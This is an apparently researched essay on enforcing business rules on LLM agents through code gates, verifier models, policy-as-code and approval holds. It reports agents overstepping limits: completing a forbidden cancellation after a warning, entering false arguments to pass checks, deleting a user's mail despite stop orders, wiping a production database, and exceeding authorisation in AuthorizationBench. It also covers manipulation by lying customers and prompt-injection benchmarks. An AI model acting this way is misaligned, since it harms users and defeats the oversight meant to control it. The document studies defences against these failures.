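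If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear on the tasks where they rejected something. For gpt-4o-mini, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its number of tasks gives the overall figure:

(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) / 50 ≈ 12.4

A gate that rejects nothing can't change a run, so the 5.0 points are probably random variation, and their confidence interval includes zero. Without them, the gain is about 10 points. Of the 31 additional successful runs, 25 were on tasks where a gate fired.

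Most of the silent failures remained with the gates in place. Without gates, the agent failed in 176 of 250 runs, and about 137 of those failures (78%) were silent. With the gates, 31 more runs succeeded. The final database is often wrong for a reason that no policy rule covers, such as the agent booking the wrong flight.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking the action. Each rejection included a reason, which also reminded the model of the rule at the moment it applied. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. Better wording seems unlikely to help in one task, though, because the customer lies about the facts to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The gate checks the booking record instead of relying on the customer's account. Agents with the gates passed that task in 16 of 16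 runs, and agents without them passed at most one in 16.

### Gates that block the wrong calls

A deterministic gate can be wrong every time. Reddy and colleagues measured how often theirs were wrong by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if that solution did not include the call either. They audited the four gates from the main tests and a fifth, for the cheapest tickets, that they had left out of those tests.

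| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Cheapest tickets | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and two bad ones. An airline that deployed it without an audit would have turned away customers with valid requests, and anyone reading the logs would have seen a rule working as written. A mistake by the read-first gate is probably less harmful, because the model can read the record and call the tool again.

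The paper attributes almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. When the researchers removed each of the five gates in turn, the success rate fell only when the cancellation gate was missing, and by just 2 points. Removing any other gate raised the rate by 3 to 6 points, even the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes. These differences may be partly noise, so the cancellation gate's perfect precision is stronger evidence in its favor than the removal test.

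Precision also doesn't count the violations a gate misses. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they wrote them for, so the scores could be lower on new tasks.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a test of ToolGuard, another set of code checks, on the airline tasks with GPT 5.4. With ToolGuard, success rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a change. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, which a company would miss if it counted only prevented violations. The checks may have lowered success by blocking actions that the policy allowed.

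### Where gates have little to do

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates where they expected no benefit. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, the tools already reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, adding gates reduced successes from 40 in 64 runs to 37, mainly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked for malformed calls never fired in 200 tasks.

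Tools rarely enforce every rule, however. Palumbo and colleagues' retail rules blocked 153 calls, including refunds to destinations the policy forbids and actions for customers whose identity the agent hadn't verified. The overall gain was small (86.3% to 87.4%), but even a rare unauthorised refund can be serious. It makes more sense to judge a tool rule by rule than to ask whether it is self-enforcing in general.

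The benefit also depends on how the model tends to fail. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, put the same gate around two open models on the airline tasks. Success rose from 39% to 54% for Qwen3-235B and from 73.0% to 75.5% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, though the smaller model's gain could be chance. Without the gate, 24% of the larger model's runs included an attempt at something the coded rules forbid, compared with 3.5% of the smaller model's runs. Most of the smaller model's bad changes were calls that the policy allowed but that had wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

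In the telecom part of the benchmark, Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of runs, but none of those changes broke a rule that a gate could check against the database. In 49 conversations, it turned on data roaming without being asked. The policy allows roaming, so the gate would not have rejected those changes.

### Showing, warning or blocking

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gate with two milder ways of applying the same rules to Qwen3-235B. In one, the tools' results included facts computed from the database, such as the time since booking, and showed which changes the rules allowed. In the other, the harness rejected a forbidden call with a warning the first time, but ran it if the model repeated it. All four versions had the full policy in the prompt.

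| Version | Forbidden changes made in 100 runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 26 | 39% |
| Tool results show what the rules allow | 4 | 52% |
| Warning, then a repeated call runs | 8 | 49% |
| Gate | 0 | 54% |

The differences in success between the last three versions could be due to chance. More informative tool results prevented most of the violations without blocking any actions, which suggests that many violations happened because the model hadn't worked out the relevant facts. In these cases, a better tool interface would help almost as much as a gate.

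A company might still want to block calls that break a rule, because the model sometimes makes them despite a warning. After 30 warnings, the model repeated the same call nine times, and eight of those calls still broke a rule. In one conversation, a customer claimed that an employee had promised a cancellation. The model acknowledged that the system had flagged the booking as ineligible, then wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture." The model had the rule, the relevant fact and a warning, but didn't follow its instructions.

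### After a rejection

A gate guarantees only that a particular call doesn't run. The task can still fail, depending on what the model does next.

The model often recovers after a rule blocks a call. Palumbo and colleagues' rules blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and 52 of those 68 runs still succeeded. In retail, 108 of the 131 runs with a blocked call succeeded. Sometimes the model should abandon the action instead. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a customer asked for a cancellation that met none of the four conditions, and the model called the tool. After the rejection, it correctly went through the conditions with the customer and explained why none applied.

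The model may also repeat the rejected call. On one task, the gate kept rejecting gpt-4o-mini's calls, and the model failed all five runs without finding a permitted plan. A harness should therefore limit the number of attempts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a model that uses up its retries can no longer make that call. The system then alerts a person and passes on the whole interaction, including the feedback from each rejection.

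The model may also find another way to do what the customer wants. In one airline task, the customer's booking doesn't qualify for cancellation, and the benchmark's reference solution is to upgrade it to business class and then cancel it. The gate correctly allows both calls. If the airline considers this a loophole, it has to change the policy, because the code enforces the policy as written.

A model can also pass the check by entering a false argument, such as an illness the customer never mentioned. A detailed rejection message helps the model correct a genuine mistake, but it also shows the model what to enter to pass the check. The airline can look for false arguments by comparing each accepted call with the rejected calls before it and with what the customer wrote.

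### When the gate itself breaks

Suppose the database times out while the gate is reading the booking. The gate can't determine whether the cancellation is allowed, but the harness still has to either run the call or block it. The gate fails open if the harness runs the call and fails closed if the harness blocks it.

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate requests. This is reasonable in an experiment that measures task success. At a live airline, a gate's rules would stop applying whenever it crashed, and anyone who could make it crash could bypass them. A gate that fails closed keeps the rules in force but turns away eligible customers during an outage. For cancellations and refunds, failing closed and passing the customer to staff is usually safer, because a delay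 is easier to fix than a wrongly cancelled booking. For a harmless action, such as saving a seating preference, the airline might let the gate fail open.

Whichever the airline chooses, the gate should report "could not check" separately from "allow". Weng and colleagues describe a check that doesn't do this in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The optional safety check asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The code returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if it can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check raised an error, but they never take effect because the check returns "allow" for every error.

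STORM, a program that writes research articles, has a similar fault. It asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer of "Yes." or "No." If the request raises an exception, the code rejects the topic. But if the model replies, the code checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. The check probably wasn't meant to fail closed on exceptions and open on unexpected replies.

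Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. They used AI agents to work out what each place in the code should check, and human reviewers confirmed the results, so the exact count depends on those judgments. The faults are ordinary programming mistakes. A better model would send fewer malformed replies and so trigger them less often, but it would not remove them.

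### Asking a second model

A gate can enforce only rules that can be checked from the call and the available records. It can't reliably determine whether a customer who wrote "fine, I suppose" has agreed to the $80 fee, or whether the agent has explained the options properly. A second model that reads the conversation can assess such questions. It can also detect skipped steps, which a gate often misses because there is no call to reject.

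Telephone support depends heavily on such steps. To fix a customer's mobile data, the agent has to diagnose the problem, ask the customer to change a setting on the phone, and check that the change worked. The agent might never change anything itself. Kang and colleagues classified 27 of the 50 requirements in the telecom policy as depending on the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy.

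Their system, PolicyGuide, adds a verifier model that follows the whole procedure:

1. Before any conversation starts, a model turns the written policy into a graph of required steps.
2. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier reads the conversation and finds the first unmet step for each open request.
3. The harness saves these positions and gives the agent an instruction, such as asking for the customer's ID.
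4. If the agent tries to make a change that the verifier hasn't authorised, the harness removes the call and runs the verifier again.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a second model reviews only the calls that would change something. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the verifier. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed in all four runs.

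| Tasks | No second model | Reviews changes only (PolicyGuard) | Follows the procedure (PolicyGuide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

In telecom, reviewing only the changes had almost no effect on the success rate, while following the procedure tripled it. In retail, where the order of steps seldom matters, neither system made a statistically significant difference. ToolGuard, the set of code checks, reached 52.0% on the airline tasks by this measure.

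A second model can't give the same guarantee as a gate, because it can misread the conversation and a persuasive customer can mislead it. Kang and colleagues tested this on 20 airline tasks with simulated customers who lied to obtain forbidden changes. They succeeded in 20.0% of runs against the agent alone, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide did best, probably because it requires tool results as evidence that a customer is eligible. The lies would have had no effect on a correctly coded rule that relied only on the booking record.

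PolicyGuide is also easy to override by design. After it blocks one unauthorised change, it allows further attempts until the customer's next message, so that a mistaken verdict can't leave the agent stuck. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 test cases, all 13 calls went through. PolicyGuide also lets calls through if the verifier breaks. A company could make the verdicts binding, but then the verifier's mistakes would block legitimate actions. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent carries out planned actions at the right moment. When they blocked every action that a model hadn't matched to its cue, one agent did worse than it had with no help.

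Palumbo and colleagues' code checks took a median of less than a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. By contrast, PolicyGuide's verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and made conversations more than five times as long.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which combines code with a cheaper kind of second model, called a decision model. Before the agent changes the database, code checks the facts in the tools' results. The decision model then answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the details. It returns probabilities instead of text, which keeps its estimated cost below a fifth of a cent per task. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the check finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and can try again.

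An experiment on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, measured the two parts separately:

| Check before each change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Decision model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, whatever it was | 50.0% |

Code provided most of the improvement. However, each figure comes from a single run per task, so the 4-point difference between code alone and both together could be chance. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the content of the checks, not just from a second attempt. But for gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change, or random ones, helped as much as the full system.

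In the airline tests, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. The telecom results improved for all eight models, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 39.5% to 80.7% and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. The telecom version also checks for untried troubleshooting steps when the agent is about to give up or transfer the customer, a failure that an ordinary gate on database changes would miss. However, these gains may depend on the test, because they disappeared when a different model played the customers.

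JevAct does not guarantee that violations are blocked, even for the rules it checks in code. After two rejections, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. If the checking code crashes, the system treats the proposal as compliant. The decision model also misses many errors. In a test on 260 recorded calls, it flagged 32 of the 101 bad calls and 2 of the 159 good ones.

Of those 101 bad calls, 42 passed every question, because the questions came from the policy and the mistakes concerned what the customer had asked for. If a customer has two bookings that qualify for cancellation, the model can cancel the wrong one without breaking any airline rule. To catch that mistake, the check would have to compare the booking number in the call with that of the booking the customer asked to cancel.

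## Where the coded rules and their facts come from

A gate that applies its rule perfectly can still give the wrong verdict, either because the rule misstates the company's policy or because one of the facts the gate receives is false. Engineers can find a misstated rule by testing the code against the written policy, but these tests can't reveal a false fact because the engineers supply the facts used in them.

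### One condition that depends on the model

Take a shorter version of the airline's policy: a customer may cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, or if she is insured and ill. In code, this is one line:

```
allow = hours_since_booking <= 24 or (insured and ill)
```

A programmer could easily put the brackets in the wrong place. The condition `(hours_since_booking <= 24 or insured) and ill` would refuse a healthy customer who booked an hour ago. The policy can also be unclear. If a customer asks to cancel after 23 hours but confirms after 25, the programmer has to decide whether she qualifies.

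Suppose the line is correct. The booking database supplies the time of booking and the insurance status, but it doesn't record whether the customer is ill. She writes that she has had a fever since Tuesday, and the model turns this into `ill = true`.

| Booked within 24 hours | Insured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Allow |
| No | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Whatever the model entered for `ill` |

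For insured customers who booked more than a day ago, the code just enforces the model's judgement. If the model gets 3% of these cases wrong, the code does too, however carefully engineers wrote and tested it.

The model might misread "I'm sick of these delays" as a report of illness, or record an illness that nobody mentioned. A better model would make fewer of these errors. But the customer might also be lying, and no model can reliably tell from a chat message whether a stranger has a fever. To check this, the airline needs another source, such as the insurer's decision on her claim.

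### Translating a written policy into code

Real policies can have dozens of rules, and coding them by hand is slow. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that uses language models to do most of the work. It writes rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for stating who may do what:

1. Ordinary code reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the names and data types that rules may use.
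2. A generator model receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
3. A hard critic, which is ordinary code, checks the draft for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. A soft critic, made of two further model calls, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the written policy.
5. The generator revises the draft using the feedback from both critics.

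A Cedar rule for the airline might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    context.tool == "cancel_booking" &&
    context.hours_since_booking > 24 &&
    !(context.insured && context.ill)
};
```

The hard critic would catch a misspelling of `insured`, but not a 48 in place of the 24, or an "or" between `insured` and `ill`, which would let every insured customer cancel. Both of those versions are valid Cedar, so only the soft critic or a human reader could detect that the policy is different.

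Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. Another research team had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied their own Cedar rules to recordings of agents at work. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record, depending on the agent's tools. On tasks designed to manipulate the agent, they blocked every such run.

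These figures measure how often the rules blocked something, whether or not the block was correct, so a rule that rejected every write would score 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the user's confirmation before a write, and the recorded runs probably seldom contained that confirmation. The blocks may therefore follow the policy exactly, but a hospital couldn't use an agent that can almost never update a record.

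Mondl and colleagues report that in their field tests, people tended to write overly strict policies for high-stakes work. This made the agent much less useful, and developers responded by switching the protection off entirely. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. The soft critic is supposed to keep rules practical, but the experiment measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether agents could still do their jobs.

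Two of the published rules also combine to forbid any stated priority on an order unless the user asked for urgency. The first, which follows the written policy, forbids marking an order as urgent ("stat") without such a request. The second forbids any priority except "stat". The second rule came from the other team's tool code, which Mondl and colleagues had a model translate into Cedar for a fair comparison. A check for contradictions would probably miss this problem, because an order with no stated priority satisfies both rules.

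A translation can also leave out a rule. The airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench allow the agent only one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues coded several dozen rules for each policy but left this one out, although it would be easy to check. Agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the airline turns that included a tool call, whether or not the coded rules were active.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on any translation of a written policy into code. A coverage check tests whether each written requirement has at least one coded rule, and would have revealed the missing limit on tool calls. A faithfulness check tests whether the written policy justifies each coded rule, and would have flagged the rule that every order must be "stat". If a check fails because the written policy is ambiguous, someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it means.

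### A proof about the code, and a model that fills in the facts

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and prove that the policy code meets its specification. A model writes a Python function for the policy, along with conditions that the function must satisfy. The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After the code passes automatically generated tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

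{*P*} *code* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true before the code runs, *Q* will be true when it finishes. For the airline, *P* could be that the number of hours isn't negative. *Q* could be that the function allows the cancellation exactly when the customer booked within 24 hours or is both insured and ill. A proof covers every combination of inputs, not just the cases someone chose to test.

However, the proof takes the function's arguments as given, and VeriGuard uses a language model to fill them in. While the agent runs, this model extracts the values from the agent's instructions, output and other available data. The proof guarantees the right verdict for `ill = true`, but doesn't show that `ill` should be true.

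In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the input text asks for an email to be sent to one address and to a second person identified only by name. The sample answer lists an address for each, so the second address is a guess. If the policy allowed only company addresses, the verified function could correctly approve a guessed address while the email went to a different address.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to manipulate agents through their instructions, tool results and memory. They compared it with a simpler guard, a model that gets the same information and directly judges whether an action complies. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the agent's model. Both guards reduced this to zero. The table shows the share of its original tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

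| Agent's model | No defence | Model as guard | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work than the simpler guard did, but the proof may not be the reason. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed none of its tasks when VeriGuard responded to a violation by ending the whole task, 38.1% when it blocked the whole action, and 63.3% when it stopped only the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so the benchmark can't show how much security the proof adds.

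VeriGuard also decided every case correctly on a test of access to hospital databases. On a test of rules for web agents, it caught 99% to 100% of violations, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model that writes the conditions for the proof can get them wrong, so a person has to check that the conditions express what the user meant.

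### What FORGE assumes about its facts

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, also depends on its facts being true, as its designers state. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. The given facts cover what has happened (such as tool calls and their results), which events may have influenced which others, and the state of the outside system, such as a user's role.

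Missing facts in this list can cause errors, as false entries can, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. Suppose the airline's records don't show that a customer has already flown part of her trip. A rule that forbids cancellation if she has flown will wrongly let her cancel. If the records instead omit her insurance, a rule that forbids cancellation unless she is covered will wrongly stop her. Engineers can therefore choose which error a gap will cause by deciding whether a rule requires a recorded fact to refuse a request or to allow it.

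Palumbo and colleagues coded two customer-service policies, one for retail and one for an airline. Many of the retail rules use system records, such as the original payment method for an order, while some of the airline rules use the conversation, including the customer's reason for cancelling and whether she asked for bags. The airline rule on confirmation accepts a "yes" from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and doesn't tie it to a particular booking, so a customer's agreement to an extra bag could count as confirmation of a later cancellation. The retail rules accept an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the action and the order.

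FORGE improved the airline results even though some of its facts came from conversations, and the gain came from cases where it intervened. Across the three models, it blocked at least one call in 33 combinations of task and model, and success on those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, success was 84.8% both with and without FORGE. These scores don't show how often the facts from conversations were right, because the benchmark doesn't check whether a confirmation was valid.

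FORGE can also base a rule on where a value came from. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Their rule required the destination of a sensitive action, such as an email address, to come from the user's request or another trusted source. They compared it with a stricter rule that forbids consequential actions once the agent has read any untrusted text. The agent used GPT-4o, now a very old model, and in all three versions the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

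| Rule | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Check where each value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| No consequential action after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Checking individual values was nearly as secure as the stricter rule and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, but it still blocked about a quarter of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The airline could similarly accept an illness only if it appears in the insurer's records. That would prevent the model from inventing one, although the insurer could still have made a mistake.

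### Salesforce's identity check

In early 2025, an engineer testing a Salesforce refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email" as proof of identity. The agent, which ran on one of the strongest models of the time, accepted the phrase and prepared to issue the refund. Salesforce improved the agent by moving identity verification to a separate function, as Mui describes in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*. The harness now doesn't let the refund process continue until that function reports success.

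Only a verified customer may receive a refund, both before and after the change. The model used to determine whether a customer was verified, and now a function does, so a customer can no longer get a refund by persuading the model that she is genuine.

How much this helps depends on what the function checks, which Mui doesn't explain. If it only confirmed that an email address belongs to a customer, anyone who knew the address could pass. A function that sends a code to the address on file and checks that the user enters it would be much harder to get past. Mui also gives no figures for fraud or for genuine customers who fail the check.

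A newer model would probably reject the engineer's phrase, but it couldn't detect a convincing impostor from the conversation alone. An identity check therefore needs outside evidence, no matter how good the model is.

Mui suggests deciding how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Checking whether a customer is verified should allow none, while the model can decide how to ask politely for an order number. Illness is harder to classify, because the airline wants a definite answer but may have no function to provide one. If it asks for a doctor's note and has the model read it, the model is again turning text into true or false, although from better evidence.

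### Rules that are hard to code

Some rules have no exact test, even when all the facts are available. Suppose the airline's agent books a hotel for a stranded passenger. Code can ensure that the agent contacts only approved hotels, but it can't ensure that the agent shares only what the hotel needs to know about the passenger. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a limit of deterministic rules.

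A better tool interface solves part of the problem. If the booking tool accepts only a name and an arrival time, the agent can't use it to pass on a medical history. But a passenger in a wheelchair needs an accessible room, so the tool may also need a field for special requests. Once that field accepts free text, someone or something has to judge what belongs in it.

Coders sometimes replace such a judgement with a number. The medical-records policy that Mondl and colleagues translated includes a rule to retrieve only the information needed. Their Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 records, a limit they chose themselves. An agent can follow it while retrieving 50 irrelevant records, and would break it by requesting 60 records that a doctor needs. The limit may still be useful against very large requests, but it isn't the written rule. Mondl and colleagues left other privacy rules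 uncoded, including those on summarising records and leaving out details that identify patients.

Code can also call a model for the part that needs judgement. Palumbo and colleagues did this with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can serve several people who shouldn't all see the same information. In their example, a manager asks whether an employee called Alex is free that week. The assistant's first draft mentions medical appointments, a family dinner and stress about work. A FORGE rule calls a model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, and blocks the draft because it does. The second draft gives only the times.

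When the model tries again, the harness limits the damage from a mistake by giving it only the rejected draft and the reason for the rejection. The model can therefore remove details from the draft but can't add new ones from Alex's messages. But the check on the draft still relies on a model's judgement, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that a missed detail would be a breach of privacy. They haven't measured how often the check misses details when someone is trying to evade it.

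Tran and colleagues propose a similar division for whole organisations. A program beside each agent would intercept its outgoing messages and actions, send clear-cut cases to coded rules, and send those that depend on context to a model. They present this as a design to develop and report no test results. They note that an attacker could still mislead the checking model by manipulating the information the agent gives it.

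### Which policies suit hard enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) offers a general way to decide between code and a model. It ranks policies from strict to fuzzy, by how precisely they can be defined, and enforcement from hard to soft. Code gives hard enforcement, while a model gives soft enforcement and may fail unpredictably. Baracaldo argues that strict policies should have hard enforcement wherever possible, and that soft enforcement is acceptable for policies that nobody can define exactly.

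Code can enforce a list of forbidden words because the rule is strict, but a fuzzy rule such as "prevent hateful speech" needs soft enforcement by a model trained to recognise such speech. A company can use both kinds of rule together. No strict rule currently exists for preventing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily, but Baracaldo thinks soft enforcement is still worthwhile because the harm can be severe.

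A strict policy should not rely on soft enforcement alone. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developer only asks the model to obey. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Access control could have enforced that instruction, since "no changes to this database" is easy to define and a database can block writes. Baracaldo doesn't object to also stating the rule in the prompt, which can help the model plan.

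This is good advice for rules like the one about the database, but Baracaldo's scheme doesn't cover where a rule's facts come from. The airline's rule looks strict, and a gate can provide hard enforcement, but some verdicts still depend on how a model reads a chat message. Classifying each condition separately is therefore more useful than classifying the whole rule.

The airline can use code to settle every request from customers who booked in the last 24 hours or have no insurance. Only requests from insured customers who booked earlier need a judgement about illness. The airline could accept the model's judgement for a cheap ticket and wait for the insurer's decision on an expensive one.

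## Approvals and the limits of the agent's authority

A coded rule determines whether an action is allowed in general, but a person may also have to approve it in a particular case. For example, the airline's rules allow an $80 fee for changing a flight only if the customer agrees to pay it.

Designers can state this requirement in the prompt, by telling the model to wait for a yes, or enforce it in code, by having the harness hold the payment until the customer releases it. A prompt instruction works only if it is still in the model's context and the model applies it to the payment and correctly identifies whether the customer's reply is a yes. If any of these conditions fails, the payment can go through without approval.

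### How code holds an action

Suppose the model requests an $80 charge to the customer's Visa card for moving her booking from Friday to Sunday. A harness that enforces approval handles the request in five steps:

1. It freezes the call by storing the tool's name and the exact arguments. The model can't edit the stored copy.
2. It shows the call to the customer. Code, not the model, writes the description from the stored arguments, including the amount, the card, the passenger and both flights.
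3. It records her decision when she presses a button, along with the time and the call she was looking at.
4. It runs only the stored call. If the model requests a payment with a different amount or card, the customer has to approve that one separately.
5. It lets the approval expire. One payment uses it up, and it also lapses after a few minutes or if the booking changes.

In code, this might look like:

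```
pending = freeze(tool_call)
answer  = ask_customer(describe(pending))    # code writes the description
record(pending, answer, time_now)

if answer == "approve" and not expired(pending) and not used(pending):
    mark_used(pending)
    run_tool(pending)                        # the stored call, not a new one
```

Many systems ask the customer to approve a summary instead. The model writes, "I can move you to Sunday for $80. Shall I go ahead?" and she says yes. But her son is on the same booking, so the model requests the fee for both passengers and she pays $160. Or Sunday's flight fills up, so the model moves her to Monday and charges another $80, treating her earlier yes as still valid. In both cases the log looks fine because it contains a question, a yes and a payment. If her approval had covered the call itself, she would have seen the $160 before paying it, and the second charge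 would have needed a second approval.

Coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had only authorized the agent to cancel their own job, and the one it picked could have belonged to someone else.

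Showing the exact arguments isn't always enough. A booking number or a long terminal command may mean nothing to the person approving it, so the code has to look up the names, dates and amounts it refers to. The arguments may also describe a category, such as "all mail older than 15 February", which covers whatever matches when the command runs. In that case, the harness should find the matching messages, freeze the list, and then show it.

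### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting her mail anyway. She had come to trust it after trying it for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

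The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running mail commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop, but it kept going. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended the processes by hand.

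All of this rests on Yue's own account and screenshots, and the cause is less certain. Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the shortened context no longer contained her instruction. This is plausible because the instruction existed only in the chat, but CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that nothing independently confirms it. A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context, as in the airline agent's goodwill cancellation.

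Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. Readers said, to Tom's Hardware's reporter or in public replies to Yue, that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop".

Tom's Hardware repeats this claim without confirming it. None of the messages in the screenshots consisted of that word alone, so if the claim is right, the harness may have passed them to the model as ordinary text.

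The extent of the damage is also unclear. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox" (Kamal Ahmed, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, 2026). That is probably an overstatement, since the commands in the screenshots targeted older mail and moved it to the trash.

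Afterwards, the agent promised to save Yue's instruction as a permanent rule in a file that compaction doesn't affect. This would keep the instruction available, but the model might still not follow it. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue approved it, her mail would have been safe whether the model had lost the instruction or failed to follow it. An even simpler protection would have been to let the agent read mail but not delete it, since it only needed to make suggestions.

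Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". But if compaction was the cause, weeks of testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never filled the context.

### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what their users authorised, using a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, published in October. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

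Each task comes with the user's instruction, a list of criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. An agent completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and exceeds its authority if it takes any of the listed actions. The two results are independent. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that finds the right fix but posts the user's code on the forum has completed the task and exceeded its authority.

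The test environment leaves the forbidden actions technically possible so that the benchmark measures the agent's restraint rather than the effect of a gate. Agents can complete every task without a forbidden action. A model plays the user. It answers questions and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes, but never warns the agent unprompted.

The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Among successful runs, 19.1% included a forbidden action, about the same as the overall rate.

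| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

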